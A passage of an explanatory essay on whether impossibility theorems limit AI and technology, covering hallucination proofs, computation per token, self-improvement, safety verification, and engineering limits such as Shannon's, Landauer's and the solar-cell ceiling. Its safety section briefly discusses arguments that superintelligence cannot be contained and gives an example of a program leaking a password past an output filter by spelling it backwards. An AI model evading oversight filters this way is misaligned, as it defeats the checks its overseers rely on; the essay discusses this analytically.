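In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Suppose that physical processes on Earth produced human minds, and that producing such minds is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP, or something exponentially unlikely happened here, perhaps on one planet among a vast number. It is easier to believe that producing such minds is tractable. The argument does not show that engineers can do it soon, because evolution took about four billion years and a whole planet.

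Children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, and they start from a genome of about three billion letters, which would fit into less than a gigabyte. So a fairly compact starting point for learning human behaviour exists, although nobody knows how to write an equivalent program.

### Errors that every model must make

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a diagonal argument to prove that no model can avoid it entirely. They list all language models of a certain kind, at every stage of their training, and all possible prompts. They then define the "correct" reply to prompt 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct reply to prompt 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least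 once.

A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. The correct reply to prompt n is now one that none of the first n models gives, so model 5 is wrong on prompt 5 and on all later prompts.

The proof's weak point is its definition of a correct answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which gives a similar proof, acknowledges that the argument presumes a truth defined outside the set of models. If prompt 1 asks for the capital of France and model 1 replies "Paris", the proof defines the correct reply as something else. As with Ingenia, this replaces the task people care about with an arbitrary one. The theorem shows that no model is right in every imaginable world, but people want a model that is right in the actual world. A program with a table of the world's capitals can correctly name the capital of any country.

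A model can make errors on infinitely many prompts and still make them rarely. For example, infinitely many prompts are more than a billion words long, but nobody sends them. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, provided the trainer knows roughly how long prompts tend to be. Their theorem assumes nothing about the structure of language, so it may require an impractical amount of data. But it shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors users meet, which must come from the data or the training method.

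Suzuki and colleagues also explain why Gödel's theorem does not force a model to make errors. A model asked whether the continuum hypothesis is true can correctly reply that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it.

Statistics explains AI systems' actual errors better than Gödel's theorems or the halting problem do. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, summarises a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that a calibrated model must hallucinate at least as often as the proportion of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things are true. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model will invent at least roughly a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

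A model can avoid such errors by abstaining. Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but is useless. Karpowicz gives the example of a model that has information about trade talks between two countries but not about their outcome. It can describe the talks and state that it lacks the outcome, though users may prefer a complete story. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem shows that even a system that is never wrong must leave open some questions that people who trust it can answer.

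Longer reasoning can reduce errors, but Xu and colleagues' theorem implies that it cannot remove them in every imaginable world. Tools such as search engines and databases make a bigger difference because they give the model information about the actual world that its training examples did not contain. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem about all computable models does not apply in that case. The remaining risk is that the source is wrong. Karpowicz shows that a program can sometimes check whether an answer stays within the evidence supplied, but a supported answer can still be false.

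In mathematics, tools can catch nearly all errors. A proof assistant such as Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so a model can produce a thousand wrong proofs and still deliver a correct one. Readers of a proof that Lean accepts don't have to trust the model that wrote it, but they do have to check that the statement it proves is the one they wanted. No such checker exists for most everyday questions.

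### Computation per token

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) base a limit on the amount of computation a language model performs. A model writes one token at a time and does a fixed amount of calculation for each, which they estimate at about N<sup>2</sup> × d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the input and d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. When they gave 17-token prompts to Llama 3.2, a small model, it always performed 109,243,372,873 operations, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an equation.

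They argue that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than this. The time hierarchy theorem implies that such tasks exist. They draw the same conclusion about AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks with little or no supervision, and add that one agent often cannot check another's work.

However, this budget covers only one token, and a model can write thousands before it answers. Llama's figure is about 6.4 billion operations per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 64 trillion. The model can also read what it has already written. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that an idealised version of this kind of model can solve every problem in P if it can first write a polynomial number of tokens.

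Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning helps, partly because each step is still subject to the same limit. But a Turing machine does far less in each step, and with enough steps it can compute anything that a computer can. They also argue that models may write far fewer tokens than many tasks require. This constraint is real, but it depends on how much computing time people are willing to pay for.

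In a study by Apple researchers, reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and a model that writes them all out will probably run out of space or make a mistake. But it can instead write a program of about ten lines that prints every move, as a sensible person would.

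Two of their other examples do not support the limit. The first is multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method, which takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps. A prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2n<sup>2</sup> tokens, so by their formula the model performs more than 4n<sup>4</sup> operations for a single token, which is more than the multiplication takes. The second is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they say means comparing about 10<sup>17</sup> routes without shortcuts. But researchers use shortcuts, as they did for the 85,900-city trip, and an agent can run the same software.

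Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and that developers are combining models with more rigorous software. Agents in late 2026 work this way, running programs, reading the results and trying again. The 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 would be hard to explain if the computation behind a single token limited what AI systems can do. Some tasks, such as listing every string of 200 letters, remain out of reach for AI systems, as they do for people and all other computers.

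### Programs that write better programs

Naam argued that self-improvement requires more resources with each generation. Winston Ewert holds that an algorithm can only create an algorithm less sophisticated than itself, which would rule out self-improvement from the start. According to Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*, Ewert bases this principle on the halting problem but acknowledges that the conclusion is new and his own.

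A simple program is a counterexample to the principle on its most natural reading. The halting tester that gives up after a million steps could also print its own text with "million" changed to "billion". The new tester gives the right answer wherever the old one did, and in many more cases. Neither solves the halting problem, but Turing's theorem allows one to be better than the other.

The principle is closer to the truth if "sophisticated" refers to complexity in Chaitin's sense, the length of the shortest program that prints something. A program that receives no input cannot print anything much more complex than itself, because the program is already a description of what it prints. But its offspring need not be less complex, since a program can print a copy of itself. Complexity is also a poor measure of ability. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of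 chess, played against itself, and within a day was beating one of the strongest chess programs. Most AI systems also learn from outside data, so the limit on programs without input does not apply to them.

Ewert expects AI to become more sophisticated without ever surpassing human intelligence. He also infers that the human mind must come from a greater, non-algorithmic intelligence. Anyone who thinks evolution produced the human mind has to reject either the principle or the idea that evolution works like an algorithm.

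Shane Legg proved a more precise result about complexity in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each next digit, and it has learned the sequence if after some point it makes no more mistakes. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns the sequence, even though the program is only slightly longer than the predictor.

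Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence that programs of up to n bits can print must itself have a complexity of at least about n, and that such predictors exist for every n. Predictive power therefore has no upper limit, but no short program can learn every sequence that a program can print.

Legg then showed that any sound formal system has a limit on how powerful it can prove a particular predictor to be. The proof is essentially that of Chaitin's theorem. If the system could prove that a predictor exceeded the limit, a short program could search for such a proof and print the predictor, but a predictor that powerful is too complex for so short a program to print.

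Powerful predictors can therefore exist without anyone being able to prove how powerful they are. Engineers can still build and test them, as they do with neural networks. Legg's definition is also very strict, since it requires a predictor to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including ones nobody would ever need to predict.

Gödel's second theorem does obstruct self-improvement if a program must prove its successor safe before building it. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered a program that acts only when a formal system F proves the action safe. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, the program would have to prove that any action F proves safe really is safe. A consistent F cannot in general prove that its own proofs are reliable, so in the simplest version of the problem the program can approve only successors that use a weaker system.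 Ewert's principle comes close to being right in this case. But the obstacle affects only programs that require this kind of proof, and developers currently judge new models by testing them.

### Proving that a system is safe

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether its outputs will always meet a given condition. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) lists the theorem among the known limits on AI safety and concludes that AI can never be 100 per cent safe. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses similar reasoning to argue that no algorithm can guarantee the containment of every possible superintelligent program.

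Yampolskiy also argues that people cannot predict every action of a system more intelligent than they are, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. But designers do not need to predict every action. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win, even though they could not foresee its moves. Yampolskiy accepts that people can approve a design on this basis.

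Rice's theorem concerns a test that works on all programs, but engineers choose which programs to build. A student can write a sorting program and prove that it works. Engineers could use only programs that come with a proof, though they would have to discard some safe programs. In 2009 a group in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, for a program of about 8,700 lines.

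Alfonseca and colleagues object that such methods work only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be a general-purpose program that takes in the state of the world. Size is an obstacle. A neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output, so questions about a single output are decidable, but they can take far too long to answer. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. They verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each, while language models have billions of adjustable numbers.

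Engineers can sometimes guarantee a property without analysing the program. For example, if they pass its output through a filter that blocks a certain password, the combined system will never print that password, whatever the program does. They only need to prove that the filter works, and that proof can be very short.

The program could still reveal the password by spelling it backwards. The designer's proof would still hold, even though the filter had failed to do what the designer wanted. Even sorting has this problem. If the only requirement is that the output be in order, a program that deletes the whole list meets it, so a second requirement is needed: the output must contain the same items as the input.

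A complete requirement is much harder to write for an AI system that acts in the world. Yampolskiy notes that people may know their goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better, and that most ways of reaching a goal have unwanted side effects. To prove that a driverless car will never hit a pedestrian, engineers would need a mathematical description of how pedestrians move and what the car's sensors can miss. If someone steps out from behind a van in a way the description leaves out, the proof does not cover the accident.

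## Ceilings in engineering and how they are passed

A proven limit on a technology applies only to devices that meet the proof's assumptions, just as the safety proof for a driverless car depends on its own assumptions. Engineers have such limits for communication lines, computer chips and solar cells, and can calculate how far the best devices fall short of them.

### Shannon's limit on communication

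In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much information a noisy line can carry. Suppose the line passes a range of frequencies B hertz wide (its bandwidth), the signal has average power S, and the noise has power N. The line's capacity in bits per second is then

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

A suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes below this rate, but no code can do so above it. The formula assumes a common type of random noise that affects all frequencies equally, and it assumes that the sender can encode very long stretches of a message together.

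A rough argument leads to the same formula. Noise blurs the signal, so the receiver can distinguish only about √(1 + S/N) levels, and a line of bandwidth B carries 2B independent values a second. An old telephone line passed about 3,100 hertz, with a signal perhaps 3,000 times as strong as the noise. That allows about 55 levels, or 5.8 bits per value. At 6,200 values a second, the line could carry roughly 35,800 bits per second. Doubling the signal's power would add only about 3,100 bits per second.

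Shannon's proof did not supply a practical code, and engineers took half a century to get close to the limit. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code with blocks of ten million bits that came within 0.04 decibels of the limit, meaning it needed less than 1 per cent more power than the theoretical minimum. They calculated that longer blocks could reduce the gap to 0.0045 decibels, or about 0.1 per cent. Better codes for this kind of line can therefore save little additional power.

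Home connections nevertheless became hundreds of times faster. By 1996 telephone modems could send 33,600 bits per second, close to the limit for an ordinary line. But the narrow bandwidth came from equipment at the telephone exchange, and the copper wire itself could carry much higher frequencies. Early broadband was still subject to Shannon's formula, but it used a bandwidth of about 1.1 million hertz, which raised the limit enough to deliver up to 8 million bits per second over the same wires.

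### Landauer's limit on computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy must rise by at least as much somewhere else. If the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the heat released is at least

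kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the principle with a single particle in a cylinder. The bit is 1 if the particle is in the top half and 0 if it is in the bottom. A piston erases the bit by pushing the particle into the bottom half, which takes at least kT ln 2 of work, and more if the piston moves fast. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes a one-bit memory built from a microscopic particle in a trap with two resting places. With slower and slower erasure, the average heat released settled at Landauer's minimum.

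Present chips use far more energy than this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far CMOS, the standard chip technology, can improve. Reliable switches need more than Landauer's minimum, because heat would otherwise flip them at random. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) gives a higher floor, arguing that CMOS transistors need a supply of at least half a volt.

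| | Joules | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum at 300 kelvin | 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 1 |
| Least energy for a reliable CMOS switch (Ho and colleagues) | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> | 10 to 350 |
| Floor for a CMOS transistor at half a volt (Loss) | 10<sup>−17</sup> | 3,500 |
| Switching a logic gate in a modern chip (Ho and colleagues) | 10<sup>−16</sup> to 10<sup>−13</sup> | 35,000 to 35 million |

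Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors, often more than the transistors themselves use. Taking both into account, Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS can reach at most about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, and newer chips have already achieved part of that gain.

### Computing without erasing

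Ho and colleagues point out that their ceiling covers only chips that throw away the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. Landauer's minimum, similarly, applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate, for example, loses information because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

A Toffoli gate can compute the AND of two bits without losing information. It passes on those two bits unchanged and flips a third bit if they are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) states that reversible gates like this have no fundamental minimum energy.

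In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run reversibly. The machine keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record. The record can need as much memory as the computation has steps. Later methods need less memory but more time, and Condon and colleagues note that nobody knows whether a general method can avoid both the extra memory and the extra time. Bennett's method also usually leaves the input in memory, and erasing it to make room for the next input still uses energy.

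Saving energy can also take more time in ordinary, irreversible circuits. Condon and colleagues analyse circuits that check whether n random bits are all 1. A circuit that combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, is fast, but the energy it wastes grows in proportion to n. A circuit that checks the bits one at a time is much slower, but the energy it wastes stays below a fixed amount however large n is.

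About a dozen research programmes have built test chips that recycle most of their switching energy. Many worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product, even though this way around the energy limit has existed in principle for half a century. DeBenedictis blames energy lost in the coils that store it between uses. A different kind of reversible gate, proposed by Loss, uses the spins of single particles at 4 kelvin. Calculations suggest that it could use less than kT ln 2 of energy per operation, but nobody has built one.

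### The limit on solar cells

In 1961, William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser published a limit on the efficiency of solar cells with a single junction, the boundary between two semiconductor layers that separates the electric charges freed by light. A particle of light, or photon, frees an electron only if its energy is at least the semiconductor's band gap. Photons with less energy pass through, while each photon with more energy frees one electron and loses the surplus as heat. In silicon, which has a band gap of 1.1 electronvolts, a blue photon of 2.8 electronvolts loses 1.7 electronvolts this way.

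The cell must also give off some light, because anything that absorbs light emits it too. If the cell absorbs A photons a second and emits E, its efficiency is

V × q × (A − E) / P

where V is the voltage, q the charge of an electron and P the power of the incoming sunlight. A smaller gap lets the cell absorb more photons but lowers the voltage it can reach, and E rises steeply with the voltage. The best compromise is a gap of about 1.34 electronvolts, which gives 33.7 per cent. The calculation assumes ordinary sunlight without lenses or mirrors, at most one electron per photon, and no avoidable losses.

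The record efficiency for a single-junction silicon cell is 28.29 per cent, as Bellini (2026) reports in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*. Silicon's band gap is not ideal, and its electrons also lose energy in collisions with each other, so its own ceiling is only about 29.4 per cent. Manufacturers can therefore gain little more efficiency from cells of this type.

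A tandem cell stacks two junctions. The upper one is made of a perovskite (a type of crystal), which has a larger gap than silicon and absorbs the high-energy photons. The rest pass through to the silicon below. If the upper gap is 1.7 electronvolts, a blue photon loses 1.1 electronvolts there, compared with 1.7 in silicon. According to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026), the theoretical limit for such cells is about 43 per cent.

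The Chinese manufacturer LONGi passed the single-junction limit in November 2023 with a tandem cell that was 33.9 per cent efficient. It reached 34.6 per cent in June 2024 and 35.5 per cent in July 2026 (pv Europe, 2026, *LONGi breaks 35.5 percent barrier for perovskite tandem cells*). Larger devices are less efficient. A cell of 261 square centimetres reached 34.3 per cent and a complete module 31.4 per cent (PV Tech, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). A module from the German institute Fraunhofer ISE, made of costlier semiconductors on germanium, has reached 34.4 per cent (Shahan, 2026, *Most Efficient Solar Module in the World*).

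Each assumption that engineers drop raises the ceiling:

| Kind of device | Ceiling | An efficiency reached |
|---|---|---|
| One junction, ordinary sunlight | 33.7% | 28.29% (silicon, 2026) |
| Perovskite on silicon, ordinary sunlight | about 43% | 35.5% (2026) |
| Any number of junctions, ordinary sunlight | about 68% | 39.5% (three junctions, 2022) |
| Any number of junctions, sunlight concentrated as far as possible | about 87% | 47.6% (four junctions, 2022) |
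| Any device that turns the Sun's heat into work at room temperature | about 95% | |

Forecasters who knew only the first row could have correctly predicted that single-junction cells would level off, but they would have been wrong to predict the same of solar cells in general. The same distinction matters for the limit on matrix multiplication, which covers only ordinary arithmetic, and for the diffusion limit on enzymes, which superoxide dismutase exceeds by attracting its target. Anyone forecasting a plateau therefore needs a reason to think people will not or cannot leave the class of devices the limit covers.

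### Limits that no redesign escapes

The last row of the table follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which applies to every device whatever its design. The blog post *No-Go Theorems* (2013) gives perpetual-motion machines and faster-than-light communication as further examples of things that physics rules out.

*The limits of science* (2025), a chapter of an online course, distinguishes "human limits", which people lack the cleverness or resources to overcome, from "hard limits", which people will probably never overcome. The speed of light is a hard limit. A television signal sent today will take about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and a better transmitter cannot shorten that time.

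This limit already affects ordinary engineering. London and New York are about 5,570 kilometres apart, so a message between them takes at least 18.6 milliseconds. Light travels more slowly in glass, and a standard optical fibre laid along the shortest route would need about 27 milliseconds. Engineers can save at most the difference, about 8 milliseconds, by sending the signal through air or hollow fibres. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock, which restricts how far apart designers can place the parts of a computer.

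A hard limit can be far beyond anything yet achieved. The fastest people have ever travelled relative to Earth is about 11 kilometres per second, on the return of Apollo 10 in 1969, which is roughly 1/27,000 of the speed of light.

Such limits are only as certain as the physical theories behind them. Relativity has passed every test for more than a century, so the speed of light is very likely a real limit. Other limits are less certain. *The limits of science* notes that escape from a black hole looked impossible until physicists came to believe that black holes slowly evaporate. Physicists are still working out whether anything that fell in could get out that way.

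### Von Neumann's proof and Bell's objection

Physicists have sometimes mistaken a limit on one class of theories for a limit on all of them. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A hidden-variable theory would add facts about each particle that fix every result in advance. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out any such theory. In 1963 two physicists still called it an "early and rather decisive answer".

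The proof depends on an assumption about averages. An electron has a property called spin, and measuring it along any direction gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. Let X be the spin along east and Y the spin along north. Their sum, X + Y, is √2 times the spin along north-east, so measuring it gives +1.41 or −1.41. Suppose a physicist prepares many electrons with X = +1. Quantum mechanics then predicts:

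| Quantity measured | Possible results | Share of positive results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1 | 100% | 1 |
| Y | +1 or −1 | 50% | 0 |
| X + Y | +1.41 or −1.41 | 85% | 1 |

The averages add up, since 1 + 0 = 1. Von Neumann assumed that they must also add up for electrons that share the same hidden facts. But hidden facts fix each result, so the average for such electrons is that result. No hidden facts can satisfy the assumption, because X and Y are each +1 or −1 and so add to 2, 0 or −2, never to 1.41 or −1.41.

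Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, objected that nothing justifies applying the assumption to individual electrons. Physicists measure X, Y and X + Y with a magnet in three different positions, so the third result need not be the sum of the other two, although the averages over all the electrons must add up.

Bell supported the objection with a simple model in which each electron carries a hidden number from a fixed range. For any direction of measurement, part of the range gives +1 and the rest gives −1, in the proportions that quantum mechanics predicts. In the example, 85 per cent of the range gives +1 along north-east. The model does what von Neumann's proof seemed to forbid, though Bell did not offer it as a serious theory of nature. The physicist David Bohm had already published a much fuller hidden-variable theory in 1952.

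Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, point out that the philosopher Grete Hermann had made the same objection in 1935, though Bell did not know of it. They also defend Hermann and Bell against recent critics. One such criticism, *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), holds that von Neumann's proof contains no mistake, because it shows only that hidden variables cannot take the same mathematical form as the usual quantities of quantum mechanics. *Hidden Variables* (2024) also defends von Neumann's analysis. Even if both defenses are right, the proof leaves theories like Bohm's possible.

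In Bohm's theory, a measurement in one place can instantly affect particles far away. In 1964 Bell published a theorem showing that, under mild assumptions, every hidden-variable theory that agrees with quantum mechanics must have this feature. Finding the questionable assumption in the old proof thus helped produce a better limit.

### What no-go theorems are good for

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, uses von Neumann's proof and several others to explain why physicists misread such results. A no-go theorem shows that a goal contradicts a set of assumptions, some about the physical world and others about the mathematics that represents it. The contradiction does not determine whether to give up the goal or one of the assumptions, but physicists often abandon the goal because they take the assumptions for granted.

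Dardashti's main example comes from particle physics. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that physicists cannot combine the symmetries of space and time with the symmetries that relate different kinds of particle, except in a trivial way. The theorem largely ended work on the problem. A few years later, three groups with other aims found nontrivial combinations, now called supersymmetry, and their first papers did not mention the theorem. The groups had used a more general kind of algebra than Coleman and Mandula had tacitly assumed.

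Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first "best understood as go theorems", because they show researchers which assumptions to try changing. If every alternative fails, the case for real impossibility becomes stronger. Dardashti chose theorems that physicists later got round, so the examples do not show that most limits can be passed. A theory that gets round a theorem also may not describe nature. For example, experimenters have found no supersymmetric particles.

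The assumptions behind Turing's theorem are easier to identify because they are part of its definitions. One way around the theorem would be a device that computes something no Turing machine can, but nobody has found one. A more modest workaround is to let a tool answer "don't know", as the tools that check Windows drivers for endless loops do.

### Value by other routes

The web page *What good are impossibility results* quotes the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who observed in 1989 that developers often keep working on a task after someone proves it impossible. She suggested that they may have some flexibility in their goals.

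Buyers of solar panels, for example, care more about the cost of electricity than about efficiency. Between 1976 and 2019, the price of panels per watt fell by more than 99 per cent after inflation. Greater efficiency contributed to this fall but could not have caused it alone, because even a perfect panel would produce only about ten times as much power as one that is 10 per cent efficient. Most of the fall had to come from cheaper materials and manufacturing.

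Shannon's formula limits how many bits a line can carry per second, but film companies can compress a film into fewer bits. They can also keep copies near their customers, so a viewer in New York does not have to wait for a signal from London. Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit, but a better algorithm may erase fewer bits. Finding a name in an unsorted list of a million can take a million comparisons, but if the list is sorted, 20 are enough.

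The limit on energy efficiency may also constrain computing less than other costs do. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. If chips become much cheaper and electricity does not, energy will make up a larger share of the cost, and the limit on efficiency will restrict how much computation people can afford.

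Some limits restrict things that have no substitute. Mars is at least 54 million kilometres from Earth, so a person on Earth who asks someone on Mars a question will always wait at least six minutes for the answer.

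## How strong the analogy is where no theorem applies

The speed of light limits how quickly a message from Mars can reach Earth, but no known law or theorem sets a limit on technology as a whole. People who predict such a limit often argue by analogy with mathematics instead. Philosophers of science have developed ways to judge arguments from analogy.

### What makes a good analogy

Some analogies are nearly as reliable as calculations. The equations for a twisted beam have the same form as those for an ideal fluid, so engineers can estimate the stresses in a beam by measuring the flow of water through a system of pipes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) contrasts this with the philosopher Thomas Reid's much weaker argument, from 1785, that the other planets might be inhabited since they resemble Earth.

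In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed setting out such arguments in a table:

| Earth | Mars |
|---|---|
| Orbits the Sun | Orbits the Sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| Supports life | May support life |

The rows of the table show how the planets resemble each other, and the columns show how the properties of each planet are connected. Reid's argument is weak on the second point because he had no evidence that having a moon or turning on an axis leads to life.

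Adding more likenesses does not strengthen an analogy if they are irrelevant. In 1964 Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do so.

Hesse therefore required that the shared features and the inferred property be causally connected in the known case, and that no known difference affect anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once compared heat to a fluid, but the comparison failed by her standard when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

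Her causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as colour, crackling and the power to melt metals. Metal points attract electricity, and he correctly predicted that they would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points.

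In 2010 Paul Bartha proposed two broader conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the inferred property in the known case, whether by a cause, a statistical pattern or a proof. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would prevent it.

Suppose we know that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, and we guess that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. A rectangle with a perimeter of 40 has sides of 10 + d and 10 − d, so its area is 100 − d<sup>2</sup>, which is largest when d is zero. The proof works because making the sides unequal always reduces the area. Nothing obvious prevents the same from being true of boxes, so the guess is worth investigating. It turns out to be correct. For example, a cube with sides of 10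 has a volume of 1,000, while a box of 12 by 12 by 6.5 has the same surface area but a volume of 936.

Passing Bartha's test makes a conclusion worth taking seriously, but it does not give the conclusion a particular probability. John Norton rejects all general tests. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) describes Norton's view that the strength of each analogy depends on a local fact about the things compared. When Galileo inferred from points of light on the Moon that it has mountains, the relevant fact was that sunlight casts shadows there as it does on Earth. On this view, anyone who argues from formal systems to technology has to find a fact that makes both of them level off.

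### Formal systems and technology compared

Hesse's table for the forecast looks like this:

| | Formal systems and halting testers | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Finitely many rules | Finitely many people and machines, working under fixed natural laws |
| Likeness | Infinitely many questions to answer | No end of problems to solve |
| Likeness | Statements about the system's own proofs | Tools that make and test other tools |
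| Difference | Fixed axioms | New evidence, instruments and materials |
| Difference | A method has to handle every case | A method has to handle the useful cases |
| Difference | One wrong answer counts as failure | Adequate performance counts as success |
| Inferred property | Some questions always remain open | Performance levels off |

The similarities are real, but the cases differ in the features the proofs rely on. The program `contrary` rules out only testers that must answer every halting question without error, and engineers usually accept less. Biologists likewise use AlphaFold without needing the best fold of every possible protein chain.

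Adding axioms does not by itself make a formal system complete, so the distinction between axioms and evidence needs care. But an engineer can find out by experiment which of two alloys is stronger, and no Gödel sentence prevents that.

Self-reference also works differently in the two cases. In the halting proof, a program takes the tester's answer about itself and does the opposite, which makes the answer wrong. No such contradiction arises when a machinist uses a lathe to cut parts for a better lathe.

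The last row is the most serious problem because its two entries describe different properties. Gödel's theorem does not imply that mathematics levels off, and mathematicians have kept proving theorems since 1931. So even a perfect analogy would support only the conclusion that technology will always leave some problems unsolved, which is compatible with endless improvement.

### The case for the analogy

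A defender of the analogy can fall back on a weaker conclusion, that many more tasks have limits nobody has noticed yet. According to textbooks on reasoning, an analogy supports a weak conclusion better than a strong one, and several analogies support a conclusion better than one does. Logicians, computer scientists, communication engineers and physicists have all found strict limits after defining a task exactly. These limits were often surprising. Nothing in the wording of the halting problem suggests that it has no solution, and even Hilbert expected the closely related decision problem to have one.

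This is a reasonable argument for expecting more limits on particular tasks. It is weaker as an argument about technology as a whole, because researchers have also found that some suspected limits do not exist, and engineers exceeded the efficiency limit on single-junction solar cells by stacking two junctions.

The analogy can also suggest what to investigate, and Karpowicz uses it only for this. He proves that when parts of a language model compete over the same fact, no way of combining their reports can have four desirable properties at once. He also states when the conflict disappears, for instance when the parts do not compete. He compares his results with Gödel's, but labels the comparison as speculation that neither supports his theorems nor follows from them.

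### Shalizi and Franzén against it

The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in the essay *Gödel's Theorem* that Gödel's result concerns deduction from axioms, which is only one source of knowledge. Some parts of physics have axioms, but scientists learn most of what they know by other means.

His objection is strong against forecasts about science in general. It does not help someone who wants a program that finds every endless loop, because Turing's theorem applies directly to that program.

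Franzén, in *Incompleteness Everywhere*, traces many false applications of Gödel's theorems to the words "consistent", "complete" and "system", which have technical meanings in logic and looser ones in ordinary speech. Zach mentions one of Franzén's examples, an internet claim that the theorems show the Bible to be "either inconsistent or incomplete". Neither the Bible nor technology is a formal system of arithmetic, and people who call technology incomplete usually mean that inventors have more to do.

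Zach agrees with these criticisms but thinks Franzén sometimes dismisses respectable philosophical arguments too quickly. Gödel's theorems can be useful in philosophy once someone makes the question precise. In 1980, for example, Hartry Field argued that physics could in principle do without numbers, because mathematics never yields physical conclusions that a purely physical theory could not reach alone. Stewart Shapiro replied in 1983 that Field's theory of space-time can encode arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem there is a statement about space-time that the theory cannot prove alone but can prove with additional mathematics. Shapiro's argument works because he translated arithmetic into Field's theory instead of relying on an analogy between them.

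### How a theorem changes the odds

Evidence makes a hypothesis more probable only if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Smoke is evidence of fire because it is more common where there is a fire. Turing's theorem holds whether or not technology levels off, so it is not evidence that technology will level off.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that technology will level off this century. This number and all the others in the example are invented. Write L for "technology levels off" and T for Turing's theorem. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives

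P(L given T) = P(L) × P(T given L) / P(T) = 0.20 × 1 / 1 = 0.20

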